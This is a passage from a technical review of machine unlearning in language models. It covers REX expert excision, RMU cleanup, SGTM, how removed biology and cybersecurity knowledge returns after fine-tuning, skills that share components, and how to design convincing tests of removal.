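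In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) recovered 11% of the knowledge after such unlearning by forcing the models to use their original experts again. They recovered only 3% when they had constrained the router during unlearning to keep choosing the same experts for retained text. REX uses the shortcut instead of blocking it, by redirecting the unwanted text to chosen experts and then deleting those experts.

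### Copying experts and separating the data

REX begins by measuring how often the router picks each expert on unwanted text and on general text, then takes the difference:

$$\Delta_i=f_i^{\text{unwanted}}-f_i^{\text{general}}.$$

Suppose the router picks one expert for 30% of biology tokens and 28% of general tokens, and another for 12% of biology tokens and 2% of general tokens. REX would copy the second expert, even though the first handles more biology tokens, because the gap between its biology and general rates is 10 percentage points, compared with 2 for the first.

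In every layer, Jin and colleagues copied the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router rows, and added a little random noise to the copies. They kept the originals but scaled them down (for biology on Qwen3.5, by a factor of 0.5). At full strength, the originals would have competed with the copies for biology tokens, and training would have taken much longer. Setting them to zero would have badly damaged the model's general ability.

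The model then trains on both kinds of text, under rules similar to those of SGTM. Only the experts and the routers can change, while the rest of the model, including the attention layers and the shared experts, stays frozen. On biology text, every expert can contribute to the prediction, but only the new ones can learn. On general text, training excludes the new experts by setting their scores to minus infinity before the router chooses, so the router can choose only the original experts, and only they learn. The routers learn from both kinds of text.

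Unlike in SGTM, the original experts already contain biology knowledge when this training starts. The masks stop them from learning more biology but do not erase what they have already learned. Jin and colleagues rely on the original experts forgetting it as they keep changing to fit general text, since nothing in that training preserves their biology knowledge. Michaud and colleagues relied on the same kind of forgetting and used the group lasso to speed it up.

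In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 on biology, the new experts had a learning rate of zero, so they only kept the knowledge they had copied from the original experts. "Relocating" therefore overstates what happened in most of the experiments. The separation depended on how far the rest of the model forgot that knowledge or came to depend on the copies.

### The two routing losses

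Two extra losses train the routers to send biology text to the new experts and general text elsewhere. The mass loss controls $\bar z$, the share of routing weight that the new experts receive, averaged over the tokens in a batch and over all the layers:

$$L_{\text{mass}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_h\max(0,\;\tau_h-\bar z)&\text{on unwanted text,}\\ \lambda_s\max(0,\;\bar z-\tau_s)&\text{on general text.}\end{cases}$$

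The floor $\tau_h$ was 0.75 for Qwen3.5 and the ceiling $\tau_s$ was 0.02, with strengths $\lambda_h=6$ and $\lambda_s=1$.

Suppose a layer picks three experts and the batch is a single biology token. The router picks two new experts with scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and an original expert with a score of 2.0. Routing weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, which are 7.39, 4.48 and 7.39, so the new experts' share is $11.87/19.26\approx 0.62$. That is 0.13 below the floor of 0.75, so the loss is about $6\times 0.13\approx 0.8$. Training lowers the loss by raising the new experts' scores or reducing the original's, until the share reaches the floor and the loss is zero.

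The rank loss applies only to general text. It requires the best-scoring new expert to stay below the selection cut-off by a margin $\delta$:

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;\delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\big)\big],$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the highest score among the new experts and $s_K$ is the $K$-th highest among the originals. In all the experiments $\delta$ was 0.1 and the strength of this loss was 30.

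For a general token in the same layer, the three best original experts might score 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and the best new expert 1.2, which would put it in third place. The cut-off $s_K$ is 1.0, so the rank loss is $0.1-(1.0-1.2)=0.3$, or 9 after multiplying by its strength. The new expert's share would be 0.09, which adds a mass loss of only 0.07. If training reduces its score to 0.95, the router no longer picks it and the mass loss disappears. The rank loss keeps lowering the score until it reaches 0.9, which leaves a safety margin.

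The mass loss alone could fail to penalise this problem. If the two best originals scored 6.0 and 5.5 instead, the new expert would still rank third, but its share would be only 0.005. That is under the ceiling, so the mass loss would be zero even though the layer would be using an expert that the developer plans to delete. The rank loss would still be 0.3. Both losses use the scores before masking, because the router will score every expert when the model is in use.

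These losses change which experts process a token, regardless of the size of the experts' weights, and they fall to zero once the routing meets its targets. The group lasso, by contrast, keeps pushing the weights of every surviving group towards zero.

The routers moved in the intended direction but often missed the targets. On biology text, the new experts' share rose from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models. On cybersecurity text, with far less training data, it rose from 15–22% to only 35–47%. On general text, the target was at most 2%, but the share in Intern-S2 was 20.2% after the biology training.

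### Excision and cleanup with RMU

After this training, Jin and colleagues delete the new experts and their router rows. They expect some unwanted knowledge to remain in the original experts, and in the attention layers and shared experts, which the training did not update. They therefore apply a short round of RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) to the remaining network.

RMU trains the model to scramble its own activations on unwanted text. At one chosen layer, it minimises

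$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}\big\|\phi_\theta(t)-c\,u\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\big\|\phi_\theta(t)-\phi_{\text{ref}}(t)\big\|_2^2.$$

$\phi_\theta(t)$ is the vector of activations for token $t$, and $\phi_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same vector before RMU. The direction $u$ is random and fixed, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. The forget term therefore moves the activations of every unwanted token towards one large, meaningless vector, while the retain term keeps those of general tokens close to their original values. When the subject is biology, later layers therefore receive nonsense as input and output nonsense.

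*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it predicts. It also finds that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. The cleanup in REX changes only the expert weights in three early layers, the seventh to ninth of 40 in Qwen3.5.

An informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, examined a 7-billion-parameter model after RMU. On unwanted prompts, the activations grew sharply at the chosen layer, as expected if the model were adding a large random vector. Removing that vector's direction from the activations recovered about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score, so much of the knowledge was still in the model, masked by the vector. The rest of the lost scores did not come back, perhaps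 because RMU had repurposed neurons that the model used to answer such questions.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

A low WMDP score straight after RMU can therefore reflect suppression rather than removal. To test how well the removal lasted, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, excluding life-science material. They compared REX with nine other unlearning methods, of which RMU was usually among the strongest. The table gives WMDP biology scores in per cent. "RMU alone" is a separately tuned run on the original model.

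| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| REX, after excision | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| REX, after excision and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, after fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

On Qwen3.5, fine-tuning undid almost all of the reduction from RMU alone, but REX kept about four-fifths of its reduction. REX did worse on Intern-S2, where fine-tuning raised the score from 29.6% to 55.0% and left only about half of the reduction. According to InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* page, Intern-S2 is Qwen3.5 with further pretraining and more training on scientific tasks. The results from the three models are therefore less independent than they seem, and a method that works on one model may work much less well on a close relative.

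Cybersecurity scores started lower, at 51% to 59%, so there was less to remove. After fine-tuning, the scores were 27.3%, 29.8% and 34.0% with REX, compared with 40.6%, 40.1% and 35.5% for the best alternative on each model. REX's advantage on Gemma 4 was only 1.5 points.

### Fine-tuning with the removed experts put back

To get the 42.8% on Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back into the cleaned model, fine-tuned the whole model, and then deleted the experts again. The figure therefore doesn't show what would happen if somebody downloaded the cut model and fine-tuned it. They also fine-tuned the cut model directly and, as a control, an original model that had received the same RMU cleanup but none of the other steps.

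| Model given the fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original after the same cleanup | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Cut and cleaned model | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Cleaned model with new experts back, cut again afterwards | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

The last row is relevant to a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the release does not have the removed experts, so the middle row is a better guide to what they could recover by fine-tuning.

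Excision alone left Qwen3.5 at 62.9% and Intern-S2 at 64.3%. Cleanup lowered both scores to about 30%, but fine-tuning then returned them to 63.0% and 64.6%, about where they were before cleanup. This suggests that excision removed some knowledge for good, at least by this test, while RMU suppressed the rest and ordinary fine-tuning undid the suppression. Gemma 4 recovered only partly, reaching 55.7% compared with 70.2% after excision alone.

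The fine-tuning data contained little or no biology, so the models are very unlikely to have learned the answers from it. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues warn that some evaluations introduce substantial new information into the model. The REX test mostly avoids this problem, but that also makes it a mild test, because an attacker would train on biology text, as Shilov and colleagues did when they tested SGTM. The REX experiments also did not include a similar model that never learned the subject, so the scores do not show how close excision came to true removal.

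Jin and colleagues explain that putting the experts back through the router helps because text related to biology then goes to the new experts. Most of what the model learns from that text is therefore stored in those experts and removed with them. This is the same idea as absorption in SGTM.

The size of the errors may also matter. A scrambled model makes large errors on anything that resembles biology, and training corrects them by undoing the scrambling. With the new experts back, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8%, so there was little left to correct. Intern-S2 scored only 61.9% at that point, far below its original 83.4%, and its score rose the most during fine-tuning. Three models, two of them related, are too few to confirm this explanation.

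### How much the new experts held

Most of the drop in scores came from cleanup with RMU after the experts were removed. On Qwen3.5, RMU accounted for 30.5 of the 50.8 points lost, or 60%. It accounted for 64% of the drop on Intern-S2 and 81% on Gemma 4.

The abstract of the REX paper reports a more flattering result, a 48.4-point drop on excision, from 80.8% for the cleaned Qwen3.5 with its new experts to 32.4% without them. Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. But before cleanup, removing the same experts lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%, so the rest of the model could still answer most of the questions. Much of the larger drop is probably due to the scrambling. When the new experts are present, they handle most biology tokens, so the scrambled experts do little harm. Deleting the new experts sends those tokens back to the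 scrambled ones.

A control on Intern-S2 confirmed that the new experts hold something specific to biology. Deleting eight random original experts from every layer, while keeping the new ones, lowered the biology score from 79.4% to an average of 78.9% over five tries. Deleting the eight new experts instead lowered it to 64.3%. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, was about the same in both cases, at 82.4% and 82.3%.

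This shows that deleting an arbitrary eight experts per layer does not have the same effect. The test is easy to pass, though, because eight random experts out of 256 handle little of the biology text once the routers have learned to favour the new ones. A harder comparison would delete the eight source experts in each layer of the original model, without any copying or training. That would show how much REX adds over pruning the experts whose use on biology text most exceeds their use on general text.

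Jin and colleagues also repeated the training on Intern-S2 with some of its rules switched off. These are biology scores before cleanup, again in per cent:

| Rules in use | With new experts | After excision | Drop on excision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| New experts not hidden from general text | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
| No routing losses | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Gradient masking alone | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |

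The full method left the least knowledge behind, and the version without the routing losses left the most. Gradient masking alone did slightly better than gradient masking combined with hiding the new experts, so the rules' effects are not additive. All four runs used the same random seed, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

The last column suggests that the routing losses made the model forget some biology altogether, rather than moving more of it into the new experts as their designers intended. Excision removed between 14 and 16 points whichever rules were in use, but with the routing losses the whole model already scored four to five points lower before any expert was deleted. That is fine for a public release, but a drawback for a developer who also wants to offer the complete model to approved researchers.

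The drop on excision hardly varied across the four versions, so most of it may come from copying the experts and weakening the originals, a step all four share. Testing a model right after that step, before any training, would help settle this.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Removing the biology lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMLU from 82.4% to 77.2%. Intern-S2 lost four points and Gemma 4 nearly six. The ten MMLU subjects that concern biology and health make up only 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decline. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on those ten subjects and from 81.7% to 79.0% on all the others.

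The cybersecurity experiments had a similar side effect. Accuracy on four computer-science subjects fell by 15 to 23 points. Because these subjects make up only 3% of MMLU, the overall score fell by less than two and a half points on each model, so the damage would be easy to miss from that score alone. Gemma 4's score on school maths also fell from 71.4% to 53.6% after the cybersecurity removal, though fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

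RMU alone did much less damage to related subjects. When Jin and colleagues applied this cleanup step to the original Intern-S2, the model scored 85.8% on the biology and health subjects, compared with 88.7% originally and 68.2% after the full REX procedure. They interpret this as evidence that RMU alone suppresses answers to the target test but leaves related knowledge in place, while excision removes both. This fits the fine-tuning results, but it also means that the more lasting method removed more related knowledge.

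Li, Pan and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with an earlier method. In the first version of their paper, they pushed a model's activations on unwanted text towards those of a novice. The model kept its college-level knowledge of biology and computer science, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, although the researchers had wanted it to keep that knowledge too.

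The training data make some of this damage likely. REX's biology forget set comes from the WMDP project, whose researchers collected papers from PubMed, a database of medical and biological research. The general text came from educational web pages. An expert that handles scientific papers about cells and disease will look like a "biosecurity" expert, because the router picks it far more often for the papers than for the web pages. The subtraction $\Delta_i$ can exclude an expert only if the router also picks it for the general text.

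Adding harmless biology papers to the general text might therefore protect the neighbouring subjects, but it could also preserve the unwanted knowledge. The WMDP researchers, Li, Pan and colleagues, had prepared such papers as a retain set but used Wikipedia text instead. They found that their method worked better when the retained text was clearly different from the unwanted text, because the model could relearn the unwanted knowledge from similar text.

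## When wanted and unwanted skills share parts

When Jin and colleagues deleted REX's biosecurity experts, the models also lost some ordinary biology knowledge. Better training data might reduce that damage but perhaps not eliminate it, because two skills may depend on the same computation. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limit on any method that controls access by shaping a model's abilities. They write that a clean separation may be impossible if the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially.

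### The argument and its premises

Call the wanted skill $A$, the unwanted skill $B$, and some computation inside the network $s$. In a medical model that should know nothing about weapons, $s$ might be whatever the model uses to work out how a virus enters a cell. The argument is:

1. Deleting components removes only what those components compute.
2. Skill $A$ needs $s$.
3. Skill $B$ also uses $s$.
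4. A network that keeps $A$ therefore keeps $s$, and relearning $B$ costs only what lies beyond $s$.

Let $C(B)$ be the amount of training a new network needs to learn $B$, and $C(B\mid s)$ the amount it needs when it already has $s$. If the argument is right, removing $B$ can raise the training needed to relearn it to at most about $C(B\mid s)$, even if $C(B)$ is a thousand times larger.

Premise 1 is true of a network's weights but not of its behaviour. Deleting one part can make $B$ fail while leaving most of the parts it uses in place, which makes $B$ even easier to relearn. However, the methods in this field also train the remaining weights. The group lasso can gradually remove a connection that only $B$ uses, even inside a neuron that $A$ needs. Deletion alone can't do this, but even the group lasso can't remove $s$ while $A$ depends on it.

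Premise 2 is easier to doubt, because skill $A$ might get the right answers on the wanted data without $s$. A Python model has to predict English comments, for example, but it could do so with a cruder English skill than the original model had. A sparsity penalty favours such a shortcut if it uses fewer components than $s$. But training would have to reach the shortcut by small steps from a network that already relies on $s$.

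On premise 3, two skills can need the same kind of computation and still use separate copies of it. Some evidence suggests that real models share components. Li and colleagues examined two neurons in a small Gemma model and found that both responded strongly to programming keywords and responded to numbers too. They concluded that pruning such neurons would harm the model's other abilities. However, two neurons are a very small sample, and a neuron can be active during a task that does not depend on it.

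The same study shows that skills can share neurons and still be easy to tell apart. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues drew a box around the activations produced by school maths problems, giving each neuron a range centred on its average. When the ranges extended 15 to 20 standard deviations either side, the box contained the maths problems and none of the Python ones. They made the model return an error message whenever its activations fell inside the box for an unwanted skill. In most of their tests, this lowered the unwanted skill by over 80% and other abilities by less than 10%. But the method leaves the weights unchanged, so it only suppresses the skill, and anyone with the weights can switch the check off.

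Wanted and unwanted skills may share the most parts when they are harmless and harmful uses of the same subject. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmless and harmful requests about a subject have the same vocabulary and syntax, produce similar activations in a model's early and middle layers, and diverge mainly in its deeper layers. A request to patch a software flaw and a request to exploit it would then share most of their processing.

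Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. When $s$ is a small part of $B$, $C(B\mid s)$ is nearly as large as $C(B)$. Python comments and a Korean newspaper may share some general language processing, but someone who wants to restore the Korean still has to teach the model Korean words. Sharing also doesn't make removal impossible. A model that learned $A$ and never saw $B$ also has $s$, so it too can learn $B$ with effort $C(B\mid s)$. An engineer can match that model and still get little protection when $B$ is easy to learn for any model that can do $A$.

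### How much a shared part can save

The CMSP learning experiment suggests how far apart $C(B)$ and $C(B\mid s)$ can be. When Michaud and colleagues included the four atomic subtasks in the training data, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit composite {0,1,2,3}, typically within $2\times10^8$ samples. When they trained on the composite alone, none of 40 networks learned it within $2\times10^9$ samples.

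The difference is larger if we count only composite samples, which made up a fifth of the mixed data. A network that succeeded with mixed data had typically trained on about 40 million composite samples, while 50 times as many were not enough without the atomic subtasks.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second computes the parity of those four results. There are 635,376 ways to choose four of the 64 task bits, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The small parities help so much because there are far fewer possible choices for each, although gradient descent does not try the choices one at a time.

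Depth mattered too, as this explanation predicts. With one hidden layer instead of two, only 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and those took longer. Widening that layer to match the deeper network's number of weights did not help; only 16 of 40 succeeded.

However, the shallow networks still learned the composite faster than deeper networks trained on the composite alone. The shallow networks had no second hidden layer to combine the small parities, so Michaud and colleagues conclude that broad training has some other advantage as well. Perhaps the atomic subtasks teach a network which 16 of the 64 bits matter. If so, two skills may share something less distinct than a single reusable part, and harder to find and delete.

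The experiment does not measure $C(B\mid s)$ directly, because the networks learned the atomic subtasks and the composite together. A pruned network retrained on $B$ alone starts with $s$ but gets no further training on it, and learning $B$ might damage it.

### An illustration: keeping {0,1,2} and removing {0,1,3}

The CMSP pruning experiments did not test sharing, because {0,1,2} and {3,4,5} have no atomic subtask in common. A harder case, which Michaud and colleagues did not report, would be to keep {0,1,2} and remove {0,1,3}.

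In the version with 18 task bits, each control bit $t$ has three task bits, and $P_t$ is their parity. The wanted label is $P_0\oplus P_1\oplus P_2$ and the unwanted one is $P_0\oplus P_1\oplus P_3$. Suppose the trained network computes each $P_t$ in its own set of neurons in the first hidden layer and combines them in the second.

| Part of the network | Needed for {0,1,2} | Needed for {0,1,3} | After successful narrowing |
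|---|---|---|---|
| $P_0$ and $P_1$ | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| $P_2$ | Yes | No | Kept |
| $P_3$ | No | Yes | Gone |
| Control bits that choose between $P_2$ and $P_3$ | No | Yes | Probably gone |

The group lasso can remove $P_3$, which never affects the label in the wanted data. It can also remove the connections from the control bits, because bits 0, 1 and 2 are always on in that data and bit 3 is always off. The narrowed network would then score about 50% on {0,1,3}, the same as guessing.

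To restore the unwanted skill, somebody would have to teach the network $P_3$ and substitute it for $P_2$. That means finding three relevant bits out of 18, a choice among 816 combinations. A new network trained on {0,1,3} alone has to find nine relevant bits, a choice among 48,620. Two-thirds of the unwanted skill remains in the network, and no setting of $\lambda$ can remove it without harming {0,1,2}.

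The network could do better by grouping the bits differently. It only has to output the parity of nine fixed bits, so it could, for example, combine two bits of $P_0$ with one of $P_2$. Then $P_0$ and $P_1$ would no longer exist as separate results that {0,1,3} could reuse. But the network starts out with the original grouping, and training on the wanted data does not push it to change.

A good comparison would be a network that has learned {0}, {1}, {2} and {0,1,2} but has never seen control bit 3 switched on. Like the narrowed network, it would have $P_0$ and $P_1$, so it should also learn {0,1,3} fairly quickly. If the narrowed network learned no faster, the skill would count as removed. Repeating the test with composites that share zero, one or two subtasks could show whether relearning gets faster as the overlap grows.

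### Giving each skill its own copy

If the network held $s$ twice, once for each skill, an engineer could delete $B$'s copy without harming $A$. But $B$ would not be much harder to relearn, because new training could connect $B$ to the remaining copy. Duplication would protect against relearning only if that copy worked solely on wanted inputs.

Copies also take up capacity. If $s$ needs a million parameters and ten skills use it, giving each skill its own copy takes ten million. The group lasso works against keeping separate copies, because it tends to merge neurons that compute the same thing.

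Each copy also has to learn $s$ from its own share of the data, which is why DEMix's separate experts did badly when they had little text. The extreme case is a separate model for each combination of skills. Roland and colleagues calculate that five combinations take five times the parameters of one ordinary model. GRAM's removable modules add at most 10% to the active parameters of the feed-forward layers, because everything the domains have in common stays in the core. For the same reason, a user without the virology module still has much of what virology requires.

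### Many circuits or one algorithm

How much a model's skills overlap depends on what makes the model general, and Michaud and colleagues leave that question open. A general model may have learned a large and varied set of circuits, each suited to a particular task. It should then be possible to build a strong specialist by transferring only the circuits for its task. Alternatively, the general model's intelligence may come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. A narrow model as strong as a general one could then be hard to make, since it would need nearly the whole algorithm.

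The two views predict different sizes for narrow models. Let $N(A)$ be the smallest number of components that preserves skill $A$. If skills are separate circuits, the number needed to preserve both $A$ and $B$ should be close to $N(A)+N(B)$. If both skills rely mostly on one shared algorithm, it should be only slightly more than $N(A)$. The views also predict different relearning speeds. Under the circuits view, a model narrowed to Python should learn Roman law about as quickly as any other small model does. Under the shared-algorithm view, it should learn almost any subject quickly, because it still has the general method and lacks only the facts.

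The evidence so far is mixed. Bair and colleagues found a few attention heads that matter a great deal for arithmetic and little for general benchmarks, which fits the circuits view. The universal heads in the same models fit the other view, as do Marosi and Antal's chess models, which handled checks without having trained on any. Both views may well be partly right, with a general core and a layer of specific knowledge on top. GRAM removed Lisp far more thoroughly than cybersecurity, which fits this picture. If this picture is right, narrowing can remove facts and formats, but the model will still learn quickly.

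### An experiment that varied entanglement

Researchers have long assumed that entanglement causes unlearning to damage wanted skills. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran the first controlled test of this assumption in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They varied the model while keeping the data and the unlearning method fixed, whereas earlier studies had varied the data or the method.

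Researchers trained six language models on Wikipedia, with the same design and the same unwanted subject, biology, as in the SGTM experiments. The models used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps and ordinary training before that. The researchers used SGTM only to separate biology from other subjects inside the model, so they did not delete the weights assigned to biology. To check the separation, they compared each model's final-layer activations on biology articles and on other articles. By three different measures, the two groups were further apart in models trained with more SGTM, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

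They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, with several settings and five seeds each, and compared the damage once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to general text, most entangled model compared with least entangled |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Raises the loss on biology, mainly on words the model predicts confidently | About 4 times |
| RMU | Scrambles activations on biology | About 4 times |
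| WDR | Trains on general text while pushing the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times |

The result for WDR is weak because the error ranges overlap. RMU did so little damage to general text that a fourfold difference hardly matters in practice. For medicine, chemistry and the environment, which none of the methods was designed to protect, WGA again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model. WDR showed the same tendency, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

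Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than entanglement. It may also have left the models poor at biology before excision, as the default form of the method did in earlier experiments. The less entangled models would then have had less biology to lose, so a rise of 0.4 in the loss might not represent the same amount of forgetting in every model. The study did not test relearning, so it supports the claim that sharing causes damage but does not show whether less sharing makes removal last.

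Sharing parts among the *unwanted* facts can have the opposite effect. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly each fact in a model was connected to others. Before unlearning, the model recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After a form of gradient ascent, those facts were the least likely to survive, and the correlation turned negative in all eight combinations of model and subject. The proposed reason is that many unwanted facts depend on the same parameters, so training against each fact damages those parameters again. After a different method, which overrides the model's answers, the correlation weakened but stayed positive.

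### How unlearned knowledge returns

By 2024 it was clear that common unlearning methods removed little. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used RMU or a method based on gradient ascent to make two chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters unlearn hazardous biology, then trained them further on general web text. With RMU, Llama-3-8B's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 71.0% to 10.8%, then rose to 72.0% after 1,000 steps of this training. In most cases 100 steps were enough for scores to recover. The 10.8% score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the unlearned model was often failing to give an answer at all.

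Some of the knowledge came back even without training. Doshi and Stickland translated the questions, reworded them, or placed five solved questions from an unrelated subject before them. One Llama model's score rose from 3.0% to 37.4% when the questions were translated into Hindi.

Deeb and Roger found evidence that shared parts do not explain these failures. Retraining on some of the forgotten facts often restored the others, even when the unlearning had no retain term and so was free to damage computations that wanted skills need. The facts included the years of historical events, which other skills are also unlikely to depend on. The unlearning methods mostly left the information where it was and made it harder to reach. A quick return after retraining is therefore not by itself a sign that two skills share parts.

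Training a new network from random weights to imitate another model removes such leftovers, and Lee and colleagues found that this works even when the teacher is a model unlearned by ordinary methods. In some cases the new network relearned the skill almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. To save compute, they also tried starting from a mixture of the unlearned model's weights and random noise. At its strongest setting, this matched the filtered model's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the compute. But the student still learns whatever the wanted skills require, so imitation can remove the remains of $B$ but not $s$.

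Newer methods do better but have not solved the problem. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested BLADE on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. On the smallest forget set, BLADE scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Both methods did worse after a single pass of training on the forgotten material. On the same benchmark, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that relearns more slowly than several older ones but still falls short of a retrained model.

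Training on harmless data can also restore unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recover forgotten content after training on text that doesn't include it, and attributes the recovery to syntax. Feng and colleagues cite a case from Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had reduced a model's biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the *retain* set raised it to 62.4%.

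### What a convincing test needs

A test of separation has to measure at least the wanted skill, the unwanted skill and the skills close to the unwanted one. General text is a poor substitute for neighbouring subjects. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* criticises methods that use ordinary web text to decide what to protect, because they leave harmless work in the same technical field exposed. REX's losses in biology and health are an example. Related facts also matter because a model may still be able to infer a forgotten fact from them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests for this and finds that the usual tests often overestimate how well unlearning has worked.

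A test needs several seeds, because entanglement varied so much among the CMSP networks that any method could look successful on a single network that happened to have little of it. It also needs a control that removes the same number of components at random, as in the REX experiments. Ideally, the control should go through the same recovery training, since that training erased the advantage of scored pruning over random pruning in Llama.

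Relearning is the hardest part to get right because a model can learn the answers from the test itself. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about these people beforehand. Without this comparison, the same improvement in an unlearned model would have looked like returning knowledge.

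Well-chosen prompts can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology answers and searched for a string of text that raised the copy's score. Adding that string to the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They estimate that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the correct answers that such attacks obtain.

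The remedy is a comparison model that never saw the unwanted data, as in the gradient masking experiments. This model should have the wanted skill. A network with random weights lacks $s$ as well as $B$, so comparing against it would make even a perfect removal look like a failure. With the right baseline, the possible results are easier to interpret:

| Return of the unwanted skill | Wanted skill | Likely meaning |
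|---|---|---|
| Much faster than in the baseline | Intact | Suppressed |
| Fast, and equally fast in the baseline | Intact | Removed, but cheap to learn |
| Slow, and equally slow in the baseline | Intact | Removed, and costly to learn |
| Slow | Badly damaged | General damage |

Unlearning risks damaging a model's general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points on hazardous questions. Some others regained little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Versions that unlearning had barely changed also regained little, since they had lost almost nothing.

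The size of the gain can mislead in milder cases too. If retraining raises one model's accuracy from 30% to 60% and another's from 50% to 60%, the second gains less, but both end up equally accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore takes models that start with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material and compares their accuracy on held-out questions after retraining.

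The retraining method also matters. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and counted the most successful, because a real attacker would do the same. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when the examples have the same format as the unlearning data. A test in only one format could therefore miss knowledge that retraining in another format would bring back.

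Deeb and Roger avoid much of this difficulty by training on some facts and testing on others, but they point out that this method does not extend to skills such as coding. Coding exercises are not independent, so practice on some will always help with the rest. For a skill, there is no good alternative to the never-exposed baseline. Training one from scratch takes a lot of compute for a language model but would take little for CMSP. Michaud and colleagues needed between five minutes and two hours for each network, including pruning and group lasso training, so one person could run the {0,1,3} test with dozens of seeds in a few days.
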